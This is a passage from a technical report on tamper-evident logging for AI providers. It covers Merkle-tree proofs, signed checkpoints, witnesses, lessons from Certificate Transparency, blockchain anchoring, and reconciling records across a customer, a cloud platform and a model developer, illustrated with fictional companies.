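Such proofs are large with a hash chain. If Northlight holds the latest hash and wants proof that its refused request is still in the log, Corbel has to send a hash for every later entry so that Northlight can recompute the chain to the end. Crosby and Wallach calculated that for a randomly chosen entry in a log of 80 million, this would take 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 megabytes, while their own design needed about 3 kilobytes.

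They used a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one is left. Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, uses a similar tree for a log of AI agents' actions, following RFC 6962, the standard for public logs of website certificates. In that format, the hash of each record, called a leaf, is

aᵢ = H(0, rᵢ)

and each hash above the leaves is H(1, left, right). The 0 and the 1 prevent anyone from passing off a hash inside the tree as a record. With four records, the rest of the tree is

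b₁₂ = H(1, a₁, a₂)

b₃₄ = H(1, a₃, a₄)

R₄ = H(1, b₁₂, b₃₄)

R₄ is the root hash. Changing any record changes its leaf and every hash above it, including the root. *Verifiable data structures*, from transparency.dev, uses a tree of the same shape to explain Trillian, a program for running such logs.

An inclusion proof shows that a particular record is under a particular root. Northlight knows record 2 and R₄, and Corbel sends it a₁ and b₃₄. Northlight computes a₂ from the record, combines it with a₁ to get b₁₂, combines that with b₃₄, and checks that the result is R₄. It never sees the other records, which in a real log would mostly belong to other customers.

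For a log of n records, the proof needs at most log₂ n hashes, rounded up. Doubling the log adds one hash. A log of a billion records therefore needs at most 30 hashes, which take up 960 bytes at 32 bytes each.

A consistency proof shows that a newer log contains everything in an older one, in the same order. Suppose Northlight kept the root from when the log had three records, R₃, and Corbel now announces R₄. Corbel sends b₁₂, a₃ and a₄, and Northlight uses them to rebuild both roots:

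R₃ = H(1, b₁₂, a₃)

R₄ = H(1, b₁₂, H(1, a₃, a₄))

If both results match the roots that Northlight holds, the first three records are the same in both versions. If Corbel had changed record 2 in between, R₃ would require the old b₁₂ and R₄ the new one, so no single value could produce both roots. A consistency proof for a billion records needs at most 31 hashes.

An operator might keep all the old hashes and change only the text of record 2. The consistency proof would still succeed, but the inclusion proof for record 2 would fail because the new text no longer produces a₂. Outsiders therefore need to ask for both proofs.

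The roots are useful as evidence only if Corbel cannot later deny having issued them. It therefore signs a checkpoint, a statement of the log's size, its root and the time:

Cₙ = Sign(n, Rₙ, time)

If Corbel signs two checkpoints and cannot produce a consistency proof between them, Northlight can take both to a court or a regulator, which can check the signatures without trusting Northlight.

Crosby and Wallach emphasise that this works only if somebody asks for the proofs, because an operator who knows that nobody will check an entry can change it undetected. Their design assumes at least one honest auditor, and it requires customers to pass on new checkpoints immediately so that they can't later help the operator undo an entry. Auditors also have to compare checkpoints from different customers, since an operator could show each customer a different log. Not every customer needs to check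 everything. Google expects clients to run the checks that need little computation, and leaves those that require the whole dataset to a small number of dedicated auditors.

Investigators often want every record of some kind, such as all the refusals for one key, and inclusion proofs cannot show that Corbel has handed over all of them. Crosby and Wallach solve this by labelling each hash in the tree with a summary of the records below it and including the label in the hash above. In the four-record log, record 2 is labelled "refusal", and so are b₁₂ and the root. The other half of the tree, b₃₄, is labelled "no refusals". Corbel can hand over record 2 with the labelled hashes a₁ and b₃₄, and Northlight can verify that the root it already holds commits Corbel to there being no other refusals. The label on b₃₄ could still be false if nobody has audited the records below it. The same technique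 lets an operator delete old records and prove that it has kept all the records it was supposed to.

To test the design, Crosby and Wallach collected four million log events from 13 servers in their department and replayed them 20 times, for 80 million in total. On one core of a 2.4 GHz desktop processor, the prototype added 1,750 events per second. Signing took 83 per cent of the processing time because the prototype signed a new root after every event. Crosby and Wallach estimated that it could add 10,500 events per second if the signing happened elsewhere. The original log took up 14.0 gigabytes and the tree another 13.6. The prototype could produce 8,600 inclusion proofs per second for events close together in the log, but only 32 per second for events scattered across a log much larger than the machine's memory.

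A provider with a billion requests a day receives about 11,600 per second on average, slightly more than the 2009 prototype could have handled even without signing. Therefore, computing power is unlikely to be the obstacle today. Signing one checkpoint per second instead of one per event would also remove nearly all of the computation spent on signing, but a new record could then go up to a second before a checkpoint covered it.

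### Signed digests and write-once storage in the cloud

Cloud customers can get some of this protection by changing a setting. AWS's CloudTrail, which records the standard event for each Bedrock call, can produce a digest file every hour. Each digest lists the hash of every log file CloudTrail delivered in that hour and refers to the previous digest, so the files in effect form a hash chain. AWS signs each digest with a key that it holds.

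In the Halden case, the log files would be in OpenRouter's storage. An OpenRouter administrator could change a line in one, but she couldn't sign a matching digest without AWS's key. If she deleted the file, the digest would still list it. Anyone who relies on the digest has to trust AWS to record the right events and sign only one version of them. That is a reasonable assumption when checking whether OpenRouter tampered with the log. The digest is much less helpful for checking AWS's own conduct, such as which safeguards it ran on a Bedrock request, because AWS would be vouching for itself.

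Write-once storage is meant to prevent changes to the log altogether. The customer sets a retention period, and the storage service won't overwrite or delete the file until that period ends. Amazon's version, S3 Object Lock, has two modes. In governance mode, users with a special permission can remove the lock. In compliance mode, nobody in the customer's account can remove it, including the main administrator, although closing the account would still destroy the files.

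Crosby and Wallach observe that write-only hardware is secure only if it operates correctly, and the same is true of a cloud service. A reader who receives a file from locked storage cannot tell from the file whether it was ever locked, so she needs the storage company to confirm that. With a signed checkpoint and an inclusion proof, she could check the record on her own computer. The two methods work well together because a hash can reveal a change but cannot restore the original. Ojewale and colleagues suggest several such arrangements, including a managed database with write-once retention, files whose hashes go to an outside timestamping service, and a log that a neutral party runs for several organisations.

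| Method | What it does | Whom the reader still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Plain hash chain | Exposes an edit if the editor doesn't rebuild the rest of the chain | Everyone who can write to the file, unless the reader has an outside copy of a later hash |
| Forward-secure log | Exposes changes to entries made before a break-in | The provider, to erase old keys, and whoever holds the first key |
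| Cloud platform's signed digests | Exposes changes by the platform's customer | The cloud platform |
| Write-once storage | Blocks changes and deletion for a set period | The storage company and, in the weaker mode, the customer's administrators |
| Merkle tree with signed checkpoints | Exposes changes to any entry under a checkpoint that an outsider has kept | At least one outsider who keeps checkpoints and asks for proofs |

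A model developer that runs its own service, such as Corbel, can cheaply protect its log better by storing it with another company. Corbel's employees would then need help from inside the storage company to alter a locked log without leaving a trace. If Corbel also owned the data centre, the lock would add much less protection.

### Four logging systems for AI

In 2026, researchers published at least four small systems that apply these methods to AI. Three come from preprints by one independent researcher, and the fourth is a proof of concept from Brown University. None of the papers reports a trial at a large provider.

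| System | Protection | Measurements | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ojewale and colleagues' audit-trail library | Hash chain in a text file | None of speed or storage | Example workflows |
| Nakrani's AuditWeave | Hash chain with numbered entries | 22 microseconds per entry; 1.2 seconds to verify 100,000 entries | One processor core |
| Zhang's PunkGo | Merkle tree and checkpoints | About 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds per action; about 400 actions per second | One desktop computer |
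| Beshane's RuntimeGuard-AI V2 | Signed receipts, and Merkle trees over batches of records | 27,193 requests per second, or about 242 if each record must reach the disk first | One Apple computer |

The systems record different things. Ojewale and colleagues put human decisions, such as approving a deployment or waiving a risk check, in the same chain as technical events, so an investigator could see who authorised the version that caused an incident. Nakrani's system links each conclusion to the documents, data and model outputs behind it, so a reviewer can work backwards from it. Beshane's system, described in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026), records whether a fixed policy allowed a request, together with a hash of that policy's source code.

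PunkGo checks each action against the agent's permissions and records only those that pass, which leaves a gap that matters for safety. In one of Zhang's tests, an agent attempted 20 actions, five of them forbidden, and the log contained only the 15 permitted ones. An investigator would probably most want to see the five that were left out. Zhang defends the choice by arguing that every attempt uses up some of the agent's limited budget, which discourages probing. But in the process the paper describes, PunkGo rejects a forbidden action before it calculates how much budget the action would use or deducts that amount, so forbidden attempts appear to use none of the budget. Zhang notes that an operator could add an option to log them.

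The performance figures are encouraging for small deployments but less informative about large ones. Nakrani's 22 microseconds is about 93 times as long as it takes to append an entry to a list in memory, but is still tiny compared with the time a model takes to answer. Verifying the chain takes about 12 microseconds per entry, so a billion entries would take over three hours on one core. Zhang's Merkle proofs are as small as the theory predicts, at 448 bytes for 10,000 records. But producing one took 19 milliseconds because the program first loads every hash in the log, and Zhang gave up on a test with 100,000 records. Better code could fix this. Ojewale and colleagues describe their library's overhead as modest but give no measurements. Beshane's paper has the most careful benchmarks, perhaps because an earlier paper on the same system claimed performance that its released code did not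 reproduce.

All four are vulnerable to an operator with full control of the machine. Nakrani acknowledges that someone who controls the storage could recompute the whole chain, and leaves keeping outside copies of the latest hash to future work. Zhang altered a record directly in PunkGo's database and showed that its inclusion proof then failed. That test, like the example of the employee who changes only record 2, leaves the rest of the log unchanged, and Zhang says that a user with full administrator rights could rebuild the tree. In Beshane's system, whoever controls the signing key can leave out records that are not yet in a signed batch, or sign a second version of the history. The Brown prototype has only the hash chain, although the wider design allows for signatures and outside timestamps.

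### Whether to answer before or after the record is safe

A hash protects a record only once the record exists. When Corbel's model produces an answer, Corbel can send it immediately and write the record a moment later, or hold the answer until the record is on disk. Beshane points out that no design avoids this choice, because if the answer goes out first, a crash before the record reaches disk can erase the only evidence of the answer.

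Two kinds of crash matter, because a program usually hands data to the operating system, which writes it to the disk later.

| When the answer goes out | If the program crashes just afterwards | If the machine loses power just afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Before any write | The record is lost | The record is lost |
| After the operating system has the record | The record normally survives | The record may be lost |
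| After the disk confirms the write | The record survives | The record survives, if the storage works as documented |

RuntimeGuard-AI V2 offers the second and third options and returns a signed receipt showing which one applied. A customer with a receipt marked as durable can later demand that the operator produce the matching record. With four parallel workers, waiting for the disk to confirm each record, rather than only for the operating system to receive it, raised the median delay from 0.14 milliseconds to 16 and cut throughput from about 27,000 requests per second to about 240. Adding workers did not help, because the program writes records one at a time to keep them in order. With disk confirmation, the median delay rose from about 4 milliseconds with one worker to 32 with eight.

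Few users would notice a 16-millisecond delay when a model takes a second or more to answer. Throughput is the harder problem. At 240 records per second per log, a provider handling 11,600 requests per second would need about 48 separate logs. Databases usually solve this by confirming many records with a single disk write. If each write covered about 48 records, one log could in principle handle the load. Beshane did not test this, and a real provider would need spare capacity for busy periods.

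If the system waits for the record to be saved to disk before sending the answer, the machine may crash between the two steps, and the log will then show an answer the customer never received. For an investigator, this is usually a better error than an unlogged answer, because it leaves something to look into. The customer's program is then likely to try again. If the retry has the same identifier and content, RuntimeGuard-AI V2 returns the original decision and receipt without creating a second record. It rejects a retry that reuses the identifier with different content.

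Language models complicate the choice because they usually send their answers a few words at a time, and the provider doesn't know the final token count until the end. Corbel could save a short opening record with the time, account, credential and model before sending the first word, then a closing record with the outcome and totals when the answer ends. A crash in between would leave only the opening record, so Corbel would lose the token count but still have evidence of the request.

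The same approach would suit an agent's tool calls, where the action can do harm before anyone records it. In PunkGo, by contrast, the agent runs a command itself and then submits the result for logging. If the agent crashes in between or doesn't report the command, the log has no record of it.

If Corbel saved its records once a second, a crash could erase up to 11,600 of them. Some crashes will be deliberate. An intruder who knew the schedule could act and then shut down the machine before the record was saved.

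Corbel also has to decide what to do when the log stops working. RuntimeGuard-AI V2 stops accepting requests if a write fails, because continuing would leave a gap in the numbering. A commercial provider would be reluctant to do this for all its traffic, since a full disk could take the whole service down. It could reasonably apply the strict rule to tool calls, unreleased models and accounts already under investigation, and let ordinary conversations continue with receipts marking the record as not yet safely stored.

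## Finding missing records and conflicting copies across providers

A signed checkpoint stops Corbel from rewriting its log unnoticed only if everyone's checkpoints come from the same log. If Corbel keeps two logs and shows each auditor a different one, every inclusion and consistency proof will still succeed. Checkpoints also can't reveal requests that Corbel never logged. Outsiders can expose conflicting copies by comparing a few hashes, but to find missing records they need someone else's record of the same traffic.

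### Two auditors with different checkpoints

Suppose two parties audit Corbel's log: Northlight, which pays the bills, and a regulator that wants to know about attempted cyberattacks. Corbel would prefer the regulator not to learn about the refused request in record 2. It can't simply change the record, because Northlight's program received the refusal and Northlight would notice. So Corbel keeps a second copy of the log in which record 2 says "answered", builds a Merkle tree over each copy, and signs both roots:

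C₄ = Sign(4, R₄, time), which goes to Northlight

C′₄ = Sign(4, R′₄, time), which goes to the regulator

This is a split view, which the documentation at pkg.go.dev, a reference site for the Go programming language, defines as two views of a log where neither is a prefix of the other. Corbel answers Northlight's questions from the first copy and the regulator's from the second. Corbel can never merge the two copies, so every later checkpoint has to continue the copy its recipient has already seen.

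If the auditors compare checkpoints for logs of the same size, they will find that the same key signed two different roots, which proves the conflict without revealing any records. If the sizes differ, Corbel's failure to produce a consistency proof will expose the conflict.

It is hard to get the auditors to compare their copies of the log. Northlight may not know that the regulator is also looking at it, and Corbel has no reason to put the two in touch.

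### Witnesses

A witness, an independent party that stores the latest checkpoint it has signed for each log, makes the comparison for them. Corbel sends each new checkpoint to the witness with a consistency proof. According to Transparency.dev, the witness signs only after verifying that proof. If the witness has already signed C₄, it will refuse to sign C′₄, because the two checkpoints have the same size but different roots. A regulator that accepts only countersigned checkpoints would reject the false copy.

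The witness sees the log's size, its root and a few hashes, but no records. This suits usage logs, which contain customers' private information. It also means that the witness will countersign a log full of false entries, as long as Corbel only adds to it.

Relying on one witness is risky, since it could go offline or do Corbel a favour. With several, the auditors have to decide how many signatures are enough. Suppose there are ten and each auditor accepts any three. Corbel can get C₄ signed by the first three and C′₄ by the next three, and no witness will see both. If Northlight requires *a* signatures and the regulator requires *b*, out of *N* witnesses, the two groups must overlap when

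a + b > N

If *d* of the witnesses would sign anything for Corbel, the auditors need a + b > N + d. Requiring seven of ten signatures from everyone would therefore tolerate three dishonest witnesses. Hacker News commenter agwa pointed out that under a proposed three-of-ten rule, whoever monitors the log would need eight signatures to be safe.

The same comment describes a simpler trick, showing someone an old checkpoint. Corbel could give the regulator a genuine, countersigned checkpoint from 14:10, seven minutes before the refusal. Auditors should therefore reject checkpoints that are more than a few minutes old. They should also be suspicious of outages. Sleevi (2016), in *November 2015 Google ‘pilot’ and ‘aviator’ logged 3 certs with invalid signatures*, warned that intermittent downtime can mask a split view, presumably because an auditor who gets no reply can't tell whether the server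 is broken or the operator is refusing to answer.

Public witnesses are still new. In April 2026, Transparency.dev listed test witnesses that anyone could use for their logs and said its team was still preparing a production witness.

### Certificate Transparency

The best evidence about how such logs work in practice comes from website certificates. A certificate is a file that identifies a site's encryption key to a browser, and companies called certificate authorities issue them. In 2011, intruders broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and issued fraudulent certificates. Browsers accepted these certificates because they trusted DigiNotar, and the owners of the affected sites had no list of issued certificates to check.

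Google engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that became an internet standard in 2013. Chrome has required it for all new certificates since April 2018, and Firefox began requiring it on desktop in 2025. Certificate authorities submit each certificate to at least two logs, which other companies usually run. Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* (2023) lists six operators that Chrome accepted at the time, including Google, Cloudflare and Let's Encrypt. Site owners, or monitoring services they pay, check the logs for certificates nobody asked for.

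In 2015 Google discovered through Certificate Transparency logs that an issuer owned by Symantec had created a certificate for google.com that Google had never requested. Symantec turned out to have issued 187 certificates without the site owners' knowledge, and the following year Google required it to log all new certificates.

Monitors have also caught the logs themselves misbehaving. Ayer, in *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, counts 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of them fatal to the log:

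| Failure | Number |
|---|---|
| The operator promised to add a certificate and never did | 6 |
| The operator added certificates too late | 5 |
| Outage of several days | 5 |
| Conflicting checkpoints | 4 |
| Lost data | 1 |
| A wrong entry | 1 |
| Compromised signing key | 1 |

The four cases of conflicting checkpoints are real split views, but none looks like an attempt to deceive. In 2016 an operator used the same key for a test log and a real one. In 2017 an operator botched a database recovery. In 2020 an operator connected test logs to the production system's storage, which ruined two logs. Ayer (2017) reported the 2017 case to a public mailing list in *Venafi has produced inconsistent STHs* (an STH, or signed tree head, is a signed checkpoint). He had kept his own copies, so he could also show that the certificate at position 90,160 was not the one he had recorded there.

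The logs were built to catch malicious operators, but Ayer observes that the logs failed because of innocent mistakes. An AI provider accused of presenting a split view could well have made an innocent mistake too. The signatures prove that two versions exist, but not whether the provider created them deliberately.

*How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (agwa.name, 2021) describes how a single flipped bit made a log called Yeti 2022 unusable. A hardware error or a cosmic ray probably flipped the bit. Web users were unaffected because certificates go to more than one log. Corbel would have no second log unless it arranged for one.

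Many of the other failures come from a compromise at the start of the process. Certificate authorities did not want to wait for a log to update its tree, so the log operator immediately returns a signed promise to add the certificate, usually within 24 hours. Browsers check the promise, not the log. As Educated Guesswork explains, an authority that colluded with two log operators could therefore get a false certificate accepted without ever publishing it. Browsers were originally supposed to swap checkpoints with each other, but none seems to have implemented this. Asking a log for proof about one certificate would also reveal which site the user was visiting. Chrome instead checks a small sample of these promises against Google's own copy of the logs, so users have to trust Google.

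Ayer recommends that log operators issue a receipt only after signing and storing a checkpoint that covers the entry. He estimates that this and two other changes, simpler storage and software that tolerates configuration mistakes, would have prevented 12 to 18 of the 23 failures. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, writes that newer logs derived from Certificate Transparency have dropped the promises, and that their users check real inclusion proofs. AI providers have no old system to accommodate, so they might as well use inclusion proofs instead of promises from the start.

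### Where the comparison breaks

Certificates are public, so anyone can read the whole log, notice a suspicious certificate and tell the site's owner. Nobody could publish Halden's shipping problems or a virologist's refused questions in the same way. Northlight could check its own entries in Corbel's log, but it would see only hashes of other customers' entries.

Key transparency is a closer match. It lets users of encrypted messaging check which keys the service has published for them. In the design described in slides from the IETF (2024), an internet standards body, each user's device checks that user's own entry, to protect privacy, while a third party checks the structure of the log. An AI log could divide the work similarly, with customers checking their own entries and witnesses checking that the log only grows, but this relies on customers wanting their entries to be there.

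The bigger difference is that a browser can refuse a certificate that comes without a log operator's promise to record it, which makes an unlogged certificate nearly useless to an attacker. An unlogged answer from an AI model works just as well as a logged one, so a customer who wants help breaking into a server has no reason to reject an answer that lacks a receipt.

Checkpoints can also reveal business secrets because each one includes the size of the log. Anyone who collected Corbel's checkpoints could plot its traffic by the minute. Corbel could pad the log with dummy entries, or show its checkpoints only to witnesses and auditors who agree to keep the numbers confidential.

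### Anchoring to a public blockchain

An operator can also publish its roots on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together so that no single company can rewrite it. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built a system that does this for AI agents. It collects an agent's actions into batches, builds a Merkle tree over each, and combines its root with the previous batch's result:

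Rₜ = H(Mₜ, Rₜ₋₁)

Here Mₜ is the root of the new batch. Only Rₜ and a pointer to the previous value go on the blockchain, a step called anchoring.

The cost estimates for anchoring on Ethereum and on a "layer 2", a cheaper network that settles its transactions on Ethereum, are based on the computation measured for each anchor in 100 transactions on a test network. They assume one action per second. An intruder who takes over the machine can still alter the records of the latest actions until the next anchor.

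| Actions per anchor | Time between anchors | Cost per 100,000 actions, Ethereum | Cost per 100,000 actions, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

An anchor costs the same however many records it covers, so a big provider can spread these prices over many records. At the same assumed fees, a provider with a billion requests a day could anchor once a minute for about $3.30 a day on a layer 2, or about $9,900 a day on Ethereum. Fees vary a lot, so these figures indicate only the rough scale.

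In a test with ten forged histories, Bindschaedler and colleagues detected all ten with anchoring and none without it. This follows from the design, since a different history produces a different root. They correctly state that anchoring was the only configuration they evaluated that lets a neutral outsider verify a log without an agreed intermediary, but the other configurations had no outside check. They compared anchoring with signed digests and transparency logs only in theory, and did not test it against witnesses.

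| | Witnesses | Public blockchain |
|---|---|---|
| Does anyone check that the log has only grown? | Yes, before signing | Not at the time; the contract stores the root it receives, and a verifier can check later |
| What must the parties agree on beforehand? | Which witnesses count, and how many must sign | Which contract and account belong to the provider |
| What can go wrong? | Too many witnesses collude or go offline | The network is unavailable, or the provider delays its anchors |
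| What does each checkpoint cost? | A proof of about a kilobyte, even for a billion records, and one signature per witness | From a fifth of a cent to about $7 at the assumed fees |

Everyone checking an operator's records needs to agree on which account to read. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that each operator publish its contract address separately, for example in a signed document. But if Corbel gave Northlight one address and the regulator another, the split view would return. Publishing the address somewhere both of them will read, such as a public register, would prevent this.

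Witnesses seem the better choice for a few large AI providers that a regulator can name in advance. Anchoring makes more sense between companies that have never dealt with each other and can't agree on whom to trust. The two can also work together. *Witnessing Sigstore's transparency log from the Ethereum blockchain* describes using Ethereum as a witness for an existing public log of software signatures.

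Neither method helps when a record was never made. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell from the log alone that an action is missing from a batch.

### A protocol for several providers

Suppose that Northlight now buys Corbel's models through Velden, a fictional cloud platform that forwards each request to Corbel's own servers. All three companies then see the traffic. (On Bedrock, where the developer sees no logs, there would be only two records to compare.) The companies could find most gaps in each other's logs with a protocol of five parts, all of which use existing techniques:

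1. Northlight gives each request a long random identifier. Velden and Corbel pass it on unchanged and store it beside their own identifiers. A retry keeps the identifier and gets a new attempt number.
2. Northlight signs the request, and Velden returns a signed receipt before the answer begins. When the answer ends, Velden signs a second receipt with the model, the outcome and the token counts. Velden and Corbel do the same between themselves.
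3. Each pair of neighbours numbers the requests between them in order. At the end of every hour, both sign the total.
4. Each company issues a checkpoint every minute, has witnesses countersign it, and sends it to its neighbours. Every receipt should then have a matching entry under a checkpoint.
5. Every hour, neighbours compare their lists of identifiers for the traffic they shared, and investigate the differences.

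In simplified form, the first signature and the opening receipt are

q = Sign_Northlight(identifier, attempt, number, fingerprint of the text, time)

p = Sign_Velden(H(q), time)

Both companies keep q and p. Velden can use q to show that it did not invent the request, and Northlight can use p to show that Velden received it. Neither signature shows which person made it, since someone with a stolen signing key could produce equally valid receipts.

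Whoever signs last has an advantage. If Velden takes the request and never returns a receipt, Northlight has only its own signature, which proves nothing about Velden. Velden should therefore send the receipt before the answer, and Northlight's program should stop sending requests if receipts stop arriving.

The sequence numbers reveal a gap in the middle of a list. If Northlight has receipts 5,001 and 5,003 but not 5,002, somebody has to account for the missing one. The signed hourly total is meant to catch receipts missing from the end of a list.

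### SCITT, a possible common format

Companies can exchange receipts only if their software can read them. The IETF's Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT) work could provide a common format. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, defines three main roles. An issuer signs a statement about an item, such as a list of a program's components. A transparency service checks the signature and whether the statement meets the service's published rules, then adds the statement to an append-only log and returns a receipt. A relying party checks the receipt before using the item, without needing to contact the service. The paper treats Certificate Transparency as a special case of this architecture, with certificate authorities as the issuers.

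The architecture was written for software supply chains but is described as applicable to others. In the Velden example, each company could be an issuer and each usage record a statement. The record could stay private, because an issuer can register a hash of it instead. An issuer can also register the same record with several independent services, which would give Corbel the spare log it lacks.

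Birkholz and colleagues state that registering a statement with a SCITT service proves only that the issuer made it, and that issuers can submit some statements and hold back others. They propose that relying parties refuse statements that come without a receipt from a service they trust. This works for a car maker that buys software, but not for AI usage when the customer would rather have no receipt.

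The architecture became a proposed standard, RFC 9943, in June 2026. According to IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, as of late November a companion document on how programs communicate with a transparency service was with the RFC editors for publication. The IETF's steering group was due to consider a format for one kind of receipt on 17 December. The page also lists 39 related documents, nearly all of them drafts from individuals. More than a dozen concern AI, including proposals for recording agents' actions and models' refusals. The working group has adopted none of the AI drafts, so a provider that built on one today would be relying on its author to keep developing it.

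### Three counts that disagree

One of these drafts, *Transformation Evidence and Coverage Reconciliation for Auditable Data Disclosure* (Doğru, 2026), describes how to find missing records by comparing a gateway's receipts with activity counters in the database behind it. A client that bypasses the gateway leaves no receipt but still changes the counters. The draft comes from a software vendor, and its one implementation has run at a single site since July 2026. The draft's rules for handling disagreements are useful for AI providers too.

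Suppose that for one hour Northlight's log has 10,000 requests, Velden's has 10,101 and Corbel's has 9,944. An auditor matches the identifiers and finds these differences:

| | Change | Count |
|---|---|---|
| **Northlight's log** | | **10,000** |
| Retries after a timeout, which Northlight logs once and Velden logs each time | +120 | 10,120 |
| Requests lost before they reached Velden | −15 | 10,105 |
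| Requests that the two companies' clocks put in different hours | −4 | 10,101 |
| **Velden's log** | | **10,101** |
| Answers from Velden's cache | −140 | 9,961 |
| Requests that Velden's own filter blocked | −30 | 9,931 |
| Refused requests that Corbel passed to a second model and logged twice | +25 | 9,956 |
| Unexplained | −12 | 9,944 |
| **Corbel's log** | | **9,944** |

The auditor finds ordinary reasons for all but 12 of the 157 requests missing from Corbel's log. Velden has no receipt from Corbel for nine of the 12. All nine fall within two seconds at 14:22, when Velden's network logged a fault, so they probably never reached Corbel. Velden has receipts with Corbel's signature for the other three, so Corbel accepted them even though they are not in its log. Corbel's system may have crashed before logging them, or an employee may have removed the entries, but either way Corbel has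 to explain why they are missing.

Comparing totals would not have been enough. If Corbel's log had also contained 12 requests that Velden never sent, the totals would have matched.

Before accusing anyone, the auditor should also rule out some innocent causes that are not in the table:

- One company logs a streamed answer as two events, as AWS does, and another logs it as one.
- One company files a request under the hour when it began, and another under the hour when it ended.
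- The gateway sent a failed request to a different provider.
- Some log files arrived late.
- One company's count leaves out tests, free usage or failed requests.

Doğru found that a three-second difference between clocks could make a properly recorded access look as if it had no receipt. The draft therefore requires companies to declare how far apart their clocks may be, and treats a request whose only receipt falls just outside the period as undecided. The person comparing the records may not count undecided cases as matches or call a missing receipt a breach. If a counter has gone backwards, the comparison for the whole period is void, so that an attacker who resets the counters gets an error instead of a clean result.

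Some explanations in the table rely on one company's claims. Only Velden knows whether 140 answers came from its cache, and it could use the label "cache" to hide traffic it sent elsewhere. Doğru requires the report to list every exclusion and the rule behind it, but accepts that this doesn't show the rule was justified. The auditor could ask Velden which earlier request put each answer in the cache, then look for that request in Corbel's log.

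### The chance of catching an omission

A regulator can't compare every record at every company, but it can check a sample of receipts. Suppose that a fraction *f* of the records that should be in Corbel's log are missing, and that the auditor picks receipts at random. The chance that one receipt has a matching record is 1 − f. The chance that all *k* receipts do is (1 − f)ᵏ, so the chance of finding at least one omission is

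1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If 0.1 per cent of the records are missing, the results are:

| Receipts checked | Chance of finding an omission |
|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing record, an auditor needs to check about 3/f randomly chosen receipts, where f is the fraction of records missing. The size of the log hardly matters, so 3,000 receipts work about as well for a log of a billion records as for one of ten million. An auditor can therefore find a provider whose logging is careless by checking relatively few receipts.

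Checking a random sample of receipts is a poor way to find a single deleted record. If Corbel removes one entry from a billion, a sample of 3,000 receipts has a 0.0003 per cent chance of including the one for that entry. The customer whose entry was removed could find the omission at once by checking all its own receipts.

### When the customer helps the provider

The formula assumes that the missing records are as likely as any others to appear in the sample. That assumption may be badly wrong if the provider chooses which records to omit.

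Suppose Corbel should have ten million records for a day but leaves out 10,000 (0.1 per cent), all from a fictional customer called Tarn. Corbel wants to hide that it served Tarn, and Tarn wants to hide what it did. An auditor who collects 3,000 receipts from Corbel's other customers has no chance of finding an omission, because every one of those receipts has a matching record. If the auditor treated the receipts as a random sample of the day's records, they would wrongly calculate a 95 per cent chance.

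The *f* in the formula should be the fraction missing among records for which an honest party has a receipt. Here that fraction is zero, and

1 − (1 − 0)ᵏ = 0

for any number of receipts. Asking Tarn for its receipts won't help, since Tarn can hand over none, or only harmless ones. Corbel and Tarn can number just the requests they are willing to show and sign a false total that matches. Witnesses would see a log that only ever grows, and a blockchain would preserve its roots perfectly.

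Certificate Transparency is also vulnerable to collusion, but its attacker eventually has to show the false certificate to a victim's browser, and Chrome may sample it. The victim of an AI-assisted break-in sees the attack but not the AI request that helped plan it.

The scheme is harder to hide when a company outside it handles the traffic. If Tarn had bought its access through Velden, and Velden was honest, Velden would have receipts for all 10,000 requests. The auditor could check those receipts customer by customer and would find the gap at the first one from Tarn. If Tarn connects directly to Corbel, no outside company handles the traffic, but chips still have to process the requests, so Corbel's total compute use may reveal the scheme.

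## Who stores the log, who can read it and for how long

An auditor can compare Velden's receipts with Corbel's log only if both companies have kept their records, and she can find out what a request contained only if someone has kept the text. But many businesses buy zero data retention (ZDR), an arrangement in which the provider does not store prompts and responses after serving the request. In 2026 this conflicted with what model developers wanted, which was to look for misuse that develops over days or weeks.

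OpenAI and Anthropic still keep some data on customers who have zero data retention (ZDR). OpenAI leaves these customers' content out of its abuse-monitoring logs but still collects what it calls system data, which includes account details, usage statistics and billing information. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company may keep flagged prompts and answers for up to two years even if the customer has ZDR. Anthropic's ZDR customers can also still use API features that store data, such as batch jobs, which the company keeps for 29 days.

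### Four possible custodians

The model developer, the cloud platform, the customer or an independent company could store the text. The choice determines who can find or destroy evidence.

| | Model developer | Cloud platform | Customer | Independent custodian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can delete records? | The developer | The platform | The customer's administrators | The custodian, under rules the others agree to |
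| Who holds the keys? | The developer, unless the customer supplies its own | The platform, unless the customer supplies its own | The customer | Preferably someone else |
| Who can search across accounts? | The developer, across its direct customers | The platform, across its own customers | The customer, across its own accounts | Nobody, unless the custodian has the keys |
| Who sees an alert? | The developer | The platform, and perhaps the developer | The customer, and perhaps the developer | Whoever the contract names |

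If Corbel stores the text, it can notice that several customers' accounts are sending parts of the same attack plan. But it can also read about Halden's shipping problems and delete anything that embarrasses Corbel. Having the customer store the text protects business secrets much better, but it is the worst choice when the customer is the suspect.

An independent custodian could hold encrypted text that it can't read and that neither Corbel nor Northlight can delete. Northlight could still make the text useless by destroying the key, so the parties would have to split the key. Secret sharing divides a key into, say, three parts, any two of which can rebuild it. If Northlight, the custodian and a regulator each held one part, Northlight could not destroy the evidence alone and the custodian could not read it alone. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed this, and their customers might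 object, since many objected to letting even one more company hold their data.

### The dispute over 30 days

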